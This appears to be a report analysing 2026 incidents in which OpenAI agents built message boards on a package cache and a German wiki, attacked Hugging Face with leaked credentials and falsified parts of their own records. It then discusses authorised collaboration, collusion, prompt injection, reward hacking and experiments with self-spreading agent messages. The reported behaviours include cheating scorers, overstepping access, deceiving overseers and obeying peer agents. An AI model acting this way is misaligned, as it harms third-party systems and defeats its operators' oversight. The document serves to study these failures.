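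OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The scope excluded the boards in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR's findings therefore show a good deal about how agents organised themselves over less than a week, but they cannot establish how often OpenAI's agents do this.

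OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It withheld figures such as the agents' budgets and limited METR to thirty word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

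The larger difficulty was the amount of material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read and summarise them. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that its examples may make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

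The size of the board is well supported, because the directory entries survive as data and the investigators could match nearly all the messages they checked to the agent that wrote them. The stories about vetoes, volunteers and promises are less certain, because an AI system chose and summarised many of them. Agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small tests.

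### The wiki case

OpenAI's agents were already using other people's websites as message boards weeks before the July board existed. On 4 September 2026, researchers from the Nightingale collective, an independent group, published an analysis of about 18,000 posts by AI agents under more than 3,700 names. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had been edited about 20 times in the previous ten years. The agents chose their own names and could have used more than one, so the number of agents may differ from the number of names.

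Each agent had an ordinary research task, which was to look up facts online in a series of rounds, usually five. In the researchers' examples, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of more than 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for a later question it had not seen before. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. If one posted the later questions and answers, another could prepare during the break and reply in time. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to edit the wiki with the access they had.

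Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and started posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. A human moderator had begun deleting their pages, and the agents made backup copies. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the agents exchanged both answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and some impersonated moderators.

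The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents came from OpenAI. They told Reuters that about half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, but anyone can choose a username. About 98.5% of the agents' edits to DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. A more specific sign was that, within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages. From 21 June, people using addresses registered to OpenAI itself visited the wiki, and a day later the agents stopped posting.

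On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company referred to the "wiki incident," where "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The statement does not confirm the researchers' counts or their interpretation of particular posts.

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond properly to findings it had not seen. It said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, rejected a security researcher's description of it as attempted hacking, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. SiliconANGLE reported OpenAI's later explanation for not disclosing the case, which was that it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but regarded the wiki posts as another example of unintended behaviour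 that it had already described in its research. Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The visits in June suggest that some employees knew even earlier, although the visits do not show who else in the company they told.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale collective had found signs of unauthorised activity on 12 more websites by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. On 17 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents misbehaving, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026).

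It is unclear whether the wiki and the July board had a common origin, but the researchers believe that they involved separate groups of agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains the July board's "zz" prefix, since the wiki agents had started the names of their backup pages with "ZZZ". The resemblance could be a coincidence, though, because the wiki agents used their prefix so that their pages would outlast a moderator who was deleting in alphabetical order, whereas the July agents used theirs to put messages at the top of a list. METR also notes that PHASEONE10841 had seen a repository called "zzhacked" when it first opened the cache.

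Mowshowitz's other argument has better support. He points out that the wiki agents had harmless tasks, so these boards cannot simply be a result of telling agents to hack. The first requests on Artifactory also support this, because they came from agents that needed a file. He also accuses OpenAI of keeping the wiki out of METR's investigation, which covered a period beginning four days after the main activity on the wiki ended. OpenAI says the period starts then because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

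The wiki researchers could read only what agents had posted, not the agents' private reasoning, which METR used to connect messages with motives. They do not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing, and some deleted wiki pages are lost. The posts show agents exchanging answers and ways round restrictions, but not what an individual agent understood about its instructions when it decided to post.

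## What makes collaboration between agents unauthorised

OpenAI calls the channels that its agents built in 2026 unauthorised, but the agents started posting to Artifactory, OpenAI's package repository, without breaking in, because it accepted their requests. In the invented company, the storage system also let A2 open B1's notes on suppliers. Whether these uses were unauthorised depends on what the people in charge had permitted, and neither system recorded that.

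### Four questions about a single use

Suppose A2 puts B1's notes into the sales report. The company can ask four questions about this use:

1. Could the agent reach the artefact?
2. Did the operator mean to give it that access?
3. Did the use serve the agent's assigned task?
4. Had someone with authority over both tasks permitted information to pass between them?

If the answer to the first question is no, the use could not have happened. If it is yes, a no to any of the other three makes the use unauthorised collaboration. A2 could open B1's notes, and they may have helped to explain the fall in profit. But nobody had decided that A2 should have access to the `audit` folder, and nobody had permitted the audit's findings to enter the report. When A2 uses A1's figures, all four answers are yes, so the use is authorised.

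Agents can have access to a shared folder without using it to collaborate. The formal model in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) therefore separates the channels that exist between agents from the exchanges that take place.

The second and third questions can have different answers because an operator may deliberately give an agent access that the agent then uses for another purpose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies how agents disclose information through their tools, gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may properly use to arrange a delivery but should not include in a request for product support. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that what an agent may do should depend on its current task, not on how long its sandbox or session lasts. On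 this view, A2's permission to use the sales figures ends with the report, even if its credential still works the next day.

The fourth question is whether whoever gave permission had the authority to give it. The manager of the sales report can let A1 and A2 share drafts but cannot give them access to the audit. B1 cannot give them access either, even by inviting A2 to read its notes, because the company assigned B1 to carry out the audit, not to decide who sees it. In July, some of OpenAI's agents acted as if a peer could give permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority over Hugging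 Face's systems, so its message did not change what either agent was allowed to do.

### Does a valid credential make a message board authorised?

There is a simple argument that OpenAI had authorised the boards on Artifactory without realising it:

1. The agents' credentials permitted them to write to Artifactory.
2. Whatever a credential permits, the operator has authorised.
3. Therefore, OpenAI had authorised the boards.

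The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is close to true, since the agents could post with the access they had for installing packages, and METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the agent that started this board used requests that required no login, so the premise would be more accurate if it referred to what the system permitted rather than what a credential permitted. The argument works equally well with that change, but it covers only the posting, not the break-ins that followed.

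The second premise is more doubtful, though there is a reason to accept it. Permissions are the part of an operator's wishes that a computer can enforce. If operators could declare any use unauthorised afterwards, an agent could never rely on the access it had.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy shows what is wrong with the premise using a computer security story he calls nearly true. A company that sold time on its computers had a compiler that customers could run. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use and saved them in a file in its home directory. For this, the company gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records.

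A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

Every check in this story worked as designed. If the second premise were true, the company would have authorised the destruction of its own billing records. But the customer had no authority over those records, and the company had given the compiler its licence so that it could save statistics. Issuing such a broad licence may have been foolish, but it authorised the loss only in the sense that the system allowed the write. If "authorised" means only that, the argument about OpenAI concludes that the system allowed the agents to post, which nobody disputes.

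Hardy explains that the compiler had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the company's authority to write the statistics, but had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. He preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", which both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold the company's capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

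The same confusion can arise between agents. Suppose the company stops A2 from reading `invoices`, and A2 asks B1 to save a summary of them in `sales-report`. B1 is allowed to read the invoices, so the storage system permits each step. B1 has become A2's deputy, using access that the company gave it for the audit.

The compiler wrote where a customer told it to, whereas OpenAI's agents decided for themselves to post messages. Capabilities might not have prevented this, because an agent with a capability for a shared cache could still fill the cache with messages. The case therefore does not show how OpenAI should have designed its systems. It does refute the second premise, because an access check can succeed without anyone having permitted what follows.

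### Has an operator who leaves a channel open consented?

A defender of the boards could give up the second premise and argue instead that OpenAI perhaps consented to agents sending messages, since it controlled Artifactory and left it open to them.

Consent normally requires someone to know what they are agreeing to. OpenAI did not enable communication between agents in many of the training environments where the first boards appeared, and it meant the agents in the July evaluations to be isolated. Other operators have also overlooked a writable store. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* cites a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which agents used a code repository to leave instructions for one another. An operator who makes this mistake may deserve much of the blame for the result, but that does not mean the operator permitted it. Similarly, the company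 in Hardy's story stored its records carelessly but did not permit their loss.

The objection is harder to answer when an operator knows about a channel and does nothing. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled the Artifactory incident in early July did not know the board existed or understand its significance. This is the company's account of its own failure, though. If someone in charge of the runs had watched the board for weeks and let it continue, that would have looked much more like permission.

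Cases where the operator never said that work should stay separate are also hard to judge. In the distributed task that Destefanis and Aste designed, agents were supposed to learn the rest of the specification from one another, so they were allowed to share that information. An agent that opened a teammate's instructions instead of asking would get the same information by a route nobody had planned. The answer to the fourth question would be yes and the answer to the second would be no. An operator who only wanted a working program might not object.

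### Judging a flow by its context

Privacy research offers a more detailed way to judge what an operator has permitted. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people should gather and share information in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. Under this theory, information can be private without being secret. For example, a patient's symptoms should reach the doctor but not an employer.

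Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Leaving out any of the five makes the description ambiguous.

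B1's notes about suppliers contain unconfirmed suspicions. B1 may share them with B2, on the condition that B2 investigates before anyone else relies on them. When A2 copies the notes into the sales report, the text stays the same, but the recipient changes and the condition is broken. The company would miss this if it checked only whether the file was confidential.

Nissenbaum uses the same method to argue that the public status of court records doesn't by itself justify putting them online. Anyone could already read the paper copies, but only by visiting the courthouse. Publishing the records online changes how the information flows, even though the records were already formally public. An agent that can search a whole workspace in seconds changes the flow of information there in a similar way. The company may have tolerated loose permissions when only a few employees used the folders,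 because none of them had time to read everything.

The five features leave out what the recipient does with the information. A colleague, Anupam Datta, urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. For agents, the third question, whether a use serves the agent's task, covers this.

Nissenbaum wrote about personal information in settings such as medicine, where people have had a long time to develop expectations. Workspaces shared by agents have few such expectations, so what counts as authorised depends more on the operator's instructions. Her theory also treats a breach of a norm as a reason to examine a practice, since the norm itself may be poor. Similarly, an unauthorised flow between agents may be harmless or even useful, and the operator may decide to permit it in future.

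### Hard cases in the invented company

The table applies the four questions to five cases in the invented company.

| Case | Could the agent reach it? | Did the company mean to give that access? | Did the use serve its task? | Had anyone permitted the flow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 reads a note that A1 left for itself | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| B1 reuses A1's correct table | yes | no | yes | no |
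| Two runs of A1 pool their totals | yes | yes | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose |
| B2 uses a password from A2's log | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| A2 repairs B1's broken file unasked | yes | no | no | no |

A1 writes "March refunds incomplete, check before using total" in the `sales-report` folder for its own next run. B1, looking for records of returned goods, lists the workspace and opens the note. A1 has done nothing outside its task. OpenAI says unauthorised communication among its agents often began this way, when an agent saved something as external memory and others noticed it.

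B1 may also read the note without using it. In an experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two agents with unrelated sequence problems saved their results under the same name, so the second result replaced the first. When the first agent looked up its result, it found 77, judged this incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. The researchers' software counted this as one agent reading another's entry, although the entry didn't affect the answer. The researchers warn that their measure shows information crossing between agents, and that this exchange may be neither relevant nor intended. If B1 discards A1's note, the company might not call it collaboration. But if the note contained a customer's bank details, reading it would matter even if B1 ignored them, because they would then be in B1's context and perhaps its log.

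One could object here that an agent has done nothing wrong unless it meant to. The agents in the experiment could not have meant to, because the store did not show who had written an entry. They were following an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, which did not mention anyone else. With one model, GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 trials with that instruction, but in only one of 50 when the researchers removed it.

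Blaming the agents would make little sense, but if B1's audit depends on an unfinished note, it may be wrong whatever B1 intended. The company still has to find out which results the note affected. The definition therefore concerns the flow of information. It uses "collaboration" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include one agent using another's work without the other's knowledge.

Intent still matters when the operator decides what to do about the agent. In July, one agent noted in its private reasoning that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. Clearer file names would not fix this behaviour, because the agent had already recognised that it might lack authorisation.

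A1 has made a table that matches product codes to suppliers. B1 needs the same information to check invoices, finds that A1's table is correct and copies it. The audit's findings are the same as if B1 had made its own table.

The company may nevertheless want the audit to be independent of the sales figures. If both tasks use one table, an error in it will appear in both, and comparing them will not reveal it. That risk remains even though the table was correct this time. But product codes are reference data of a kind companies often share, and the manager might well have agreed if B1 had asked. The use is unauthorised because nobody had agreed to it, but the best response may be to allow it next time.

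Suppose the company starts A1 twice on the same sales records, and the two runs exchange totals. This is teamwork if the company started two runs to finish sooner, but it defeats the purpose if the company wanted two independent totals to compare, because the runs will agree even when both are wrong. The agents' instructions could be identical in both cases.

Some agents on the July board formed what METR calls "exact task teams", groups with the same task that worked together to solve it or to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, so having the same task did not authorise them to work together. The agents on DseWiki also pooled answers. This is a particular problem in a test, because the result no longer measures what each agent can do.

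**A password in a log.** B2 is investigating a possible overpayment and finds A2's password for the customer payment system in a log. B2 may have found the password by accident, but using it would be a separate step. B2 would gain the access that the company had given A2 for a different task, and the payment system would record A2 as the agent responsible. Being easy to find doesn't make the password B2's to use. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used were exposed on the public internet, but that didn't give anyone permission to use them. This is the clearest of the five cases, and B2 should report the password without using it.

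**An unrequested repair.** A2 notices that a column in B1's list of discrepancies is out of line, and corrects it. The repair doesn't help with the sales report, and A2 had no permission to edit the audit, so the use fails the last three questions even if the correction is right. A2 may also have misunderstood the file. B1 could have moved the column deliberately, or B2 could be halfway through using the old version. The experiment with the sequence problems showed that one agent can easily overwrite another's work without knowing it, and an agent that edits on purpose may know little more about who depends on the file.

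People may still disagree about emergencies. If the broken file were about to trigger thousands of pounds in mistaken payments and nobody was available to ask, the company might be glad that A2 had stepped in.

### Collusion, prompt injection, reward hacking and teamwork

Researchers use "collusion" in both narrow and broad senses. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it narrowly, as agents secretly coordinating against the designer's rules in a way that benefits them at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also requires secrecy but adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent. *Colosseum* (2026) emphasises that the group of agents steers a cooperative system away from its intended objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that it may be hard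 to ascribe intent to simpler systems.

B1's copying of a correct table is not collusion in the narrow sense, because it involves no secret, joint plan or victim. Collusion can also happen when every flow of information is permitted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Competitors are normally free to look at one another's prices, so the problem is what they charge, not an unauthorised flow of information.

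The July board fits the narrow definition only in part. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe it as the open counterpart of secret collusion, since the agents posted where others could read, although some also falsified parts of their own records. Self-interest also describes it poorly, because some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Under the broad definition of unwanted cooperation, the board was plainly collusion. An operator who uses the word therefore needs to say which meaning they intend.

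In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to change a model's behaviour by placing text where the model will read it. Suppose a supplier writes "approve all invoices" in small print on a bill and B1 obeys. An outsider has manipulated B1, but B1 has not used another agent's work. If B1 copies the instruction into its notes and A2 then acts on it, there has been both an injection and an unauthorised flow. But A2 can also misuse B1's notes when they contain no instructions and no attacker is involved. Zheng and colleagues distinguish adversarial injection from accidental widening of an agent's scope.

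OpenAI defines reward hacking as completing a task in an unintended way to earn a higher reward or get it more easily. One agent can do this alone. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original and copied it into its submission. Much of the activity on the July board was both reward hacking and unauthorised collaboration. When agents there worked together towards valid solutions, their collaboration was still unauthorised but not reward hacking.

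Permitted collaboration may look exactly like unauthorised collaboration. OpenAI trains some agents to communicate about a shared task through a tool it provides, and does not regard communication as a problem in itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can click "Add Your Agent" and let their agents coordinate on a shared message board. The board that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face served the same basic function as these. An operator therefore cannot tell permitted from unauthorised collaboration by looking for message boards, and has to know what the people responsible for the agents had agreed to.

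### What an explicit rule would settle

Most of the disputes in the invented company arise because nobody decided in advance. The company could settle them with a few written rules:

- Agents may read and edit only the folders for their own task, and opening any other file counts as a breach even if the agent does not use it.
- Any agent may read the table of product codes.
- When the company starts two runs to check each other, neither may see the other's results until both have finished.
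- An agent that finds a password or a fault in another task's files reports it to the manager in charge of both tasks and changes nothing, even in an emergency.
- A practice that employees have noticed and tolerated becomes permitted only when that manager approves it in writing.

Another company could reasonably decide each point differently, for instance by allowing emergency repairs or treating reading as harmless. An agent would then have a rule to follow, and an investigator could judge its actions without guessing what the manager would have wanted.

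Rules like these cannot settle every case. Someone still has to judge whether a use serves a task, and facts that agents handle together can be hard to separate. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that this may make strict separation infeasible. Individually acceptable flows of information may also combine into an unacceptable one. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) therefore proposes judging each disclosure by what the recipient already knows and where the information will go next. Suppose the company lets B2 tell A2 the total value of disputed invoices, without naming any supplier. If A2 already knows that only one supplier sent bills that month, it can work out which supplier is in dispute and may then tell the directors.

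## Why agents accept and pass on what other agents leave behind

A written rule only helps if agents still follow it when another agent's message conflicts with it. According to METR, the instructions for OpenAI's July tasks told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Agents discussed this rule at length on the message board, yet many spent days on plans they had picked up from one another.

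### Facts, instructions and goals

In the invented company, suppose that B1's notes contain these three lines:

- Supplier 12 charged 4% more than the agreed price.
- Leave supplier 12 out of all cost totals until further notice.
- We need to get supplier 12 replaced.

If A2 copies the 4% into the sales report, it treats B1's output as fact. If it removes the supplier from its totals, it treats B1's message as an instruction. If it starts looking for more evidence against the supplier, it adopts B1's goal.

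When A2 opens the file, all three lines enter its context in the same way. The operator's instructions are already there, usually in a system prompt, which is text that the harness puts at the start of the context. Models generally give the system prompt more weight than the contents of a file. But both are text, and A2 may read B1's second line as an order even though B1 wrote it for B2.

If A2 accepts a wrong fact, it still does its own task, but the report contains an error. An instruction changes what A2 does next, and a goal can change many later actions, including some that B1 never thought of, because A2 works out what would serve the goal. A2 also needs different checks for each. It could compare the 4% with the invoice, if it had permission to open it. No document in the audit would show whether it should obey the second line, because that depends on whether B1 has any authority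 over the sales report.

### What agents took from the July board

The July agents tested some of one another's claims. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags. Another later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the method worked. METR reports that on 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face after a second agent reproduced an exploit and posted the result.

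The agents did not test the claim that the scorer would read their transcripts. PHASEONE10841 repeated the claim to the board's main coordinator, which organised much of its work around it. An agent could check a flag against its own target, but its run ended before it could see how the scorer treated an answer. The coordinator also read in PHASEONE10841's notes that someone had already inspected some source code, and decided not to repeat the inspection. Relying on notes in this way saves work when they are right, but it also lets mistakes pass from one agent to the next.

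An agent can use some of what other agents leave behind without trusting them. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Whether a key works doesn't depend on who left it or why, so the agents did not need to know.

An agent that receives an instruction needs to know who gave it. The agent that accepted a peer's "GO" had first noted, in private reasoning that OpenAI published, that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. It then accepted that authorisation from a peer. Another agent saw a coordinator's request to wait and reasoned that it should respect the hold and ask for permission.

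A similar mistake appeared in the investigation. METR had asked an AI agent to analyse the malicious change that one of the attackers submitted to Hugging Face's code. A second AI agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the board had approved the change. But the board had no more authority over Hugging Face's code than the attacker did.

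An agent adopts a goal when it starts choosing its own actions to serve that goal. The search for Hugging Face credentials began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 found a dataset it could not open and posted a question about it. Other agents made the search their task, and one found working credentials the next day. On 11 July an agent called MARB051 saw the reproduced exploit, judged it more important than its current project, and switched to the attack. It then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work, which helped pass the goal on. Another agent noted in its reasoning that it had begun with an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

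Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They mainly adopted a new means to a goal they already had, which is probably easier to accept than a wholly new goal.

### Why OpenAI's agents joined in

Impossible tasks are the best supported of the causes that OpenAI and METR propose. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. If this figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR describes how such a task could lead an agent to the board. An agent that could not exploit its target often thought of downloading another version of the software, so it began probing the package repository, where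 other agents were leaving messages.

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of targets are impossible, which is higher than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag another way.

An unsolved task was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI divided its tens of thousands of agents evenly among the tasks, at least 4,000 had one of the 198, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. An impossible task was not necessary for this kind of behaviour either, since the agents on DseWiki had ordinary questions to look up. The 93% figure also mixes two effects, because an agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for help but probably also kept running after others had finished, which gave it more time to find the board.

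Persistence has the same problem. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to keep working on hard problems, and according to its technical report, agents were more likely to join the board when they had more reasoning effort available. OpenAI set the effort limits, so the comparison is more informative than if agents had chosen how long to work. But agents that can work longer also have more chances to come across the board, so the result doesn't show whether more effort made them more willing to join or only gave them more opportunity.

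Some evidence from training suggests that rewards encouraged agents to persist by unintended means. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges and used them to change the time. OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like this. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. This increase would be expected if the rewards encouraged probing, but confirming the cause would require a similar run without those rewards.

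OpenAI also believes that its agents learned to improvise channels by generalising from multi-agent training. Communicating through OpenAI's collaboration tool helped them succeed in that training, so they may have learned to look for other agents even when the tool was unavailable. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not demonstrated it. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That pattern could also arise if agents found channels by accident and training then rewarded the most useful exchanges.

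The two models in the attack don't help to decide between these explanations, because OpenAI trains its frontier models in general to use the collaboration tool. A better test would compare similar models with and without that training. A researcher told METR that collaboration training might also explain why agents seemed to treat one another's requests as instructions, but this was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

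Agents were also ready to help one another. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their tasks. They did so because they thought the board's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". These motives are hard to separate. For example, one agent that considered inspecting some code for another noted that its own task would not benefit, but that the collective might find a general route.

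A general wish to help also doesn't explain when agents joined. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% took part afterwards. Their willingness to help probably didn't change that morning, but the attack had become much more likely to succeed.

Agents may also have found it easy to act on one another's messages because most ran the same model. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. It suggests that similar models working on similar tasks may already have shared much of that context.

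### Agents that refused

Some agents read the same board and declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers, judged this "clearly unethical" and decided against it. Another concluded that the activity was infrastructure hacking and that it should not join. A post on the board rejected the attack as outside the task. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, which may have prevented some harm but was also unauthorised.

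OpenAI's post gives examples of refusals but no count. METR's figure of over 90% covers only agents that had spent at least four hours on the board, so it may leave out those that looked and left. But even a few refusals show that none of the proposed causes made joining inevitable, since agents with similar tasks, and probably in most cases the same model, made opposite decisions about the same activity.

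### What OpenAI's production settings changed

The software and instructions around the model also affected its behaviour. The July evaluations left out many of the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, including its production system prompts. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. The technical report also describes a fall to less than 1% of the baseline in preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's system prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

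These comparisons suggest that the model's behaviour depended heavily on its surroundings. They can't show which part mattered, because the harness and the prompt changed together. A system prompt that reminds an agent of its limits may explain most of the difference, or the harness may have removed some of the opportunities for the behaviour.

An operator also can't tell from a relative figure how many agents would still misbehave. If half of all agents compromised infrastructure before the change, a 100-fold fall would leave one in 200, or about 100 agents in a group of 20,000. In a connected group, even one may cause serious trouble. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others to use. The test counted compromised infrastructure, so it also doesn't measure how often agents in the production settings would still believe or obey one another.

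### Messages that researchers designed to spread

OpenAI's agents wrote to one another without anyone telling them to. In engineered experiments, by contrast, researchers give one agent a message designed to spread and see how far it gets. Lee and Tiwari (2024) did this with malicious prompts that copied themselves from agent to agent, like a computer virus.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on after adopting them. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate messages and kept the ones that spread best. The results therefore show how well messages found by deliberate search can spread, not how often such messages arise on their own.

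The first of their two settings was a team of six coding agents that shared a workspace and could send one another direct messages. The researchers gave one agent a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI dominance over humans. This agent could only send messages, while the others also had files and a programming job. At the end, the system warned the others that it was about to erase their contexts and let them save whatever mattered to them. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file then contained a clear argument for the cause.

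Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B took up the cause of AI dominance, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Messages also spread less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, because that teammate then had to pass the message on.

Agents that adopted a cause did not always do much harm in support of it. In 20 trials of the AI-dominance message with Gemini 3 Flash, agents fairly often wrote code to preserve or spread the message, but an agent went as far as sending a request to the surrounding cloud system in only one trial.

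In the second setting, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages for ten turns each. The system then cleared their contexts, and any agent that had picked up the message met a new partner, forming a chain. Each agent had its own sandbox, so the message could survive the clearing only in that agent's own files. Some messages promoted causes, while others asked agents to act, from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

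### How stored files carried the messages

Each agent in the chain started with an empty memory file and a second file describing its character and aims. The harness loaded this second file into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent could edit it. An agent that saved a message there would therefore read it in its next session as part of its own instructions. The table shows how well the action messages spread from each location.

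| Where the agent had its copy | Share of later infected agents | Partner infected | Agent failed to pass it on | Partner did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| system-prompt file, put there by the researchers | first agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| system-prompt file, saved by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between 55% and 17% comes from agents that never passed the message on. When agents did pass it on, their partners accepted it about 71% of the time if it was saved in the system-prompt file and 55% if it was saved elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that agents often missed or dismissed a message outside their system prompt. But the agents chose where to save it, so those that used an ordinary file may have been less convinced from the start.

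Stored text could also bias an agent's answer to an ordinary request. To test this, the researchers let agents look through their files and then asked them questions related to the cause. One agent's files argued that AI minds have inherent worth. When asked how to replace a group of outdated AI agents smoothly, it said that what it had just read made it the wrong one to advise. The system had erased the conversation that produced those files, so only the stored text could have carried the bias forward.

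The messages often changed along the chain because agents reworded them and combined them with their existing instructions. One message that initially promoted American dominance became a concern about the computer system the agents were running on. The altered messages continued to infect new agents at much the same rate, so an operator who looked only for the original idea could miss later versions.

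*Thought Virus* (2026) found that a bias could likewise weaken but persist as it spread through a network of six agents. The researchers introduced the bias by giving one agent text that seemed unrelated to it. It spread through conversations, so the result is not evidence about stored memory. The experiment by Das and colleagues is a closer parallel, because some agents in it passed on harmful goals through shared files. Researchers supplied the goals in both that experiment and the mind-virus chain. Both experiments therefore show that a file can carry a goal to a later run, but not that agents often invent such goals themselves.

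### What made the messages fail

The strongest protection in the chain was a short system-prompt warning about self-spreading ideas. Agents given this warning were almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers designed to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its partner to remove the message from the partner's instructions.

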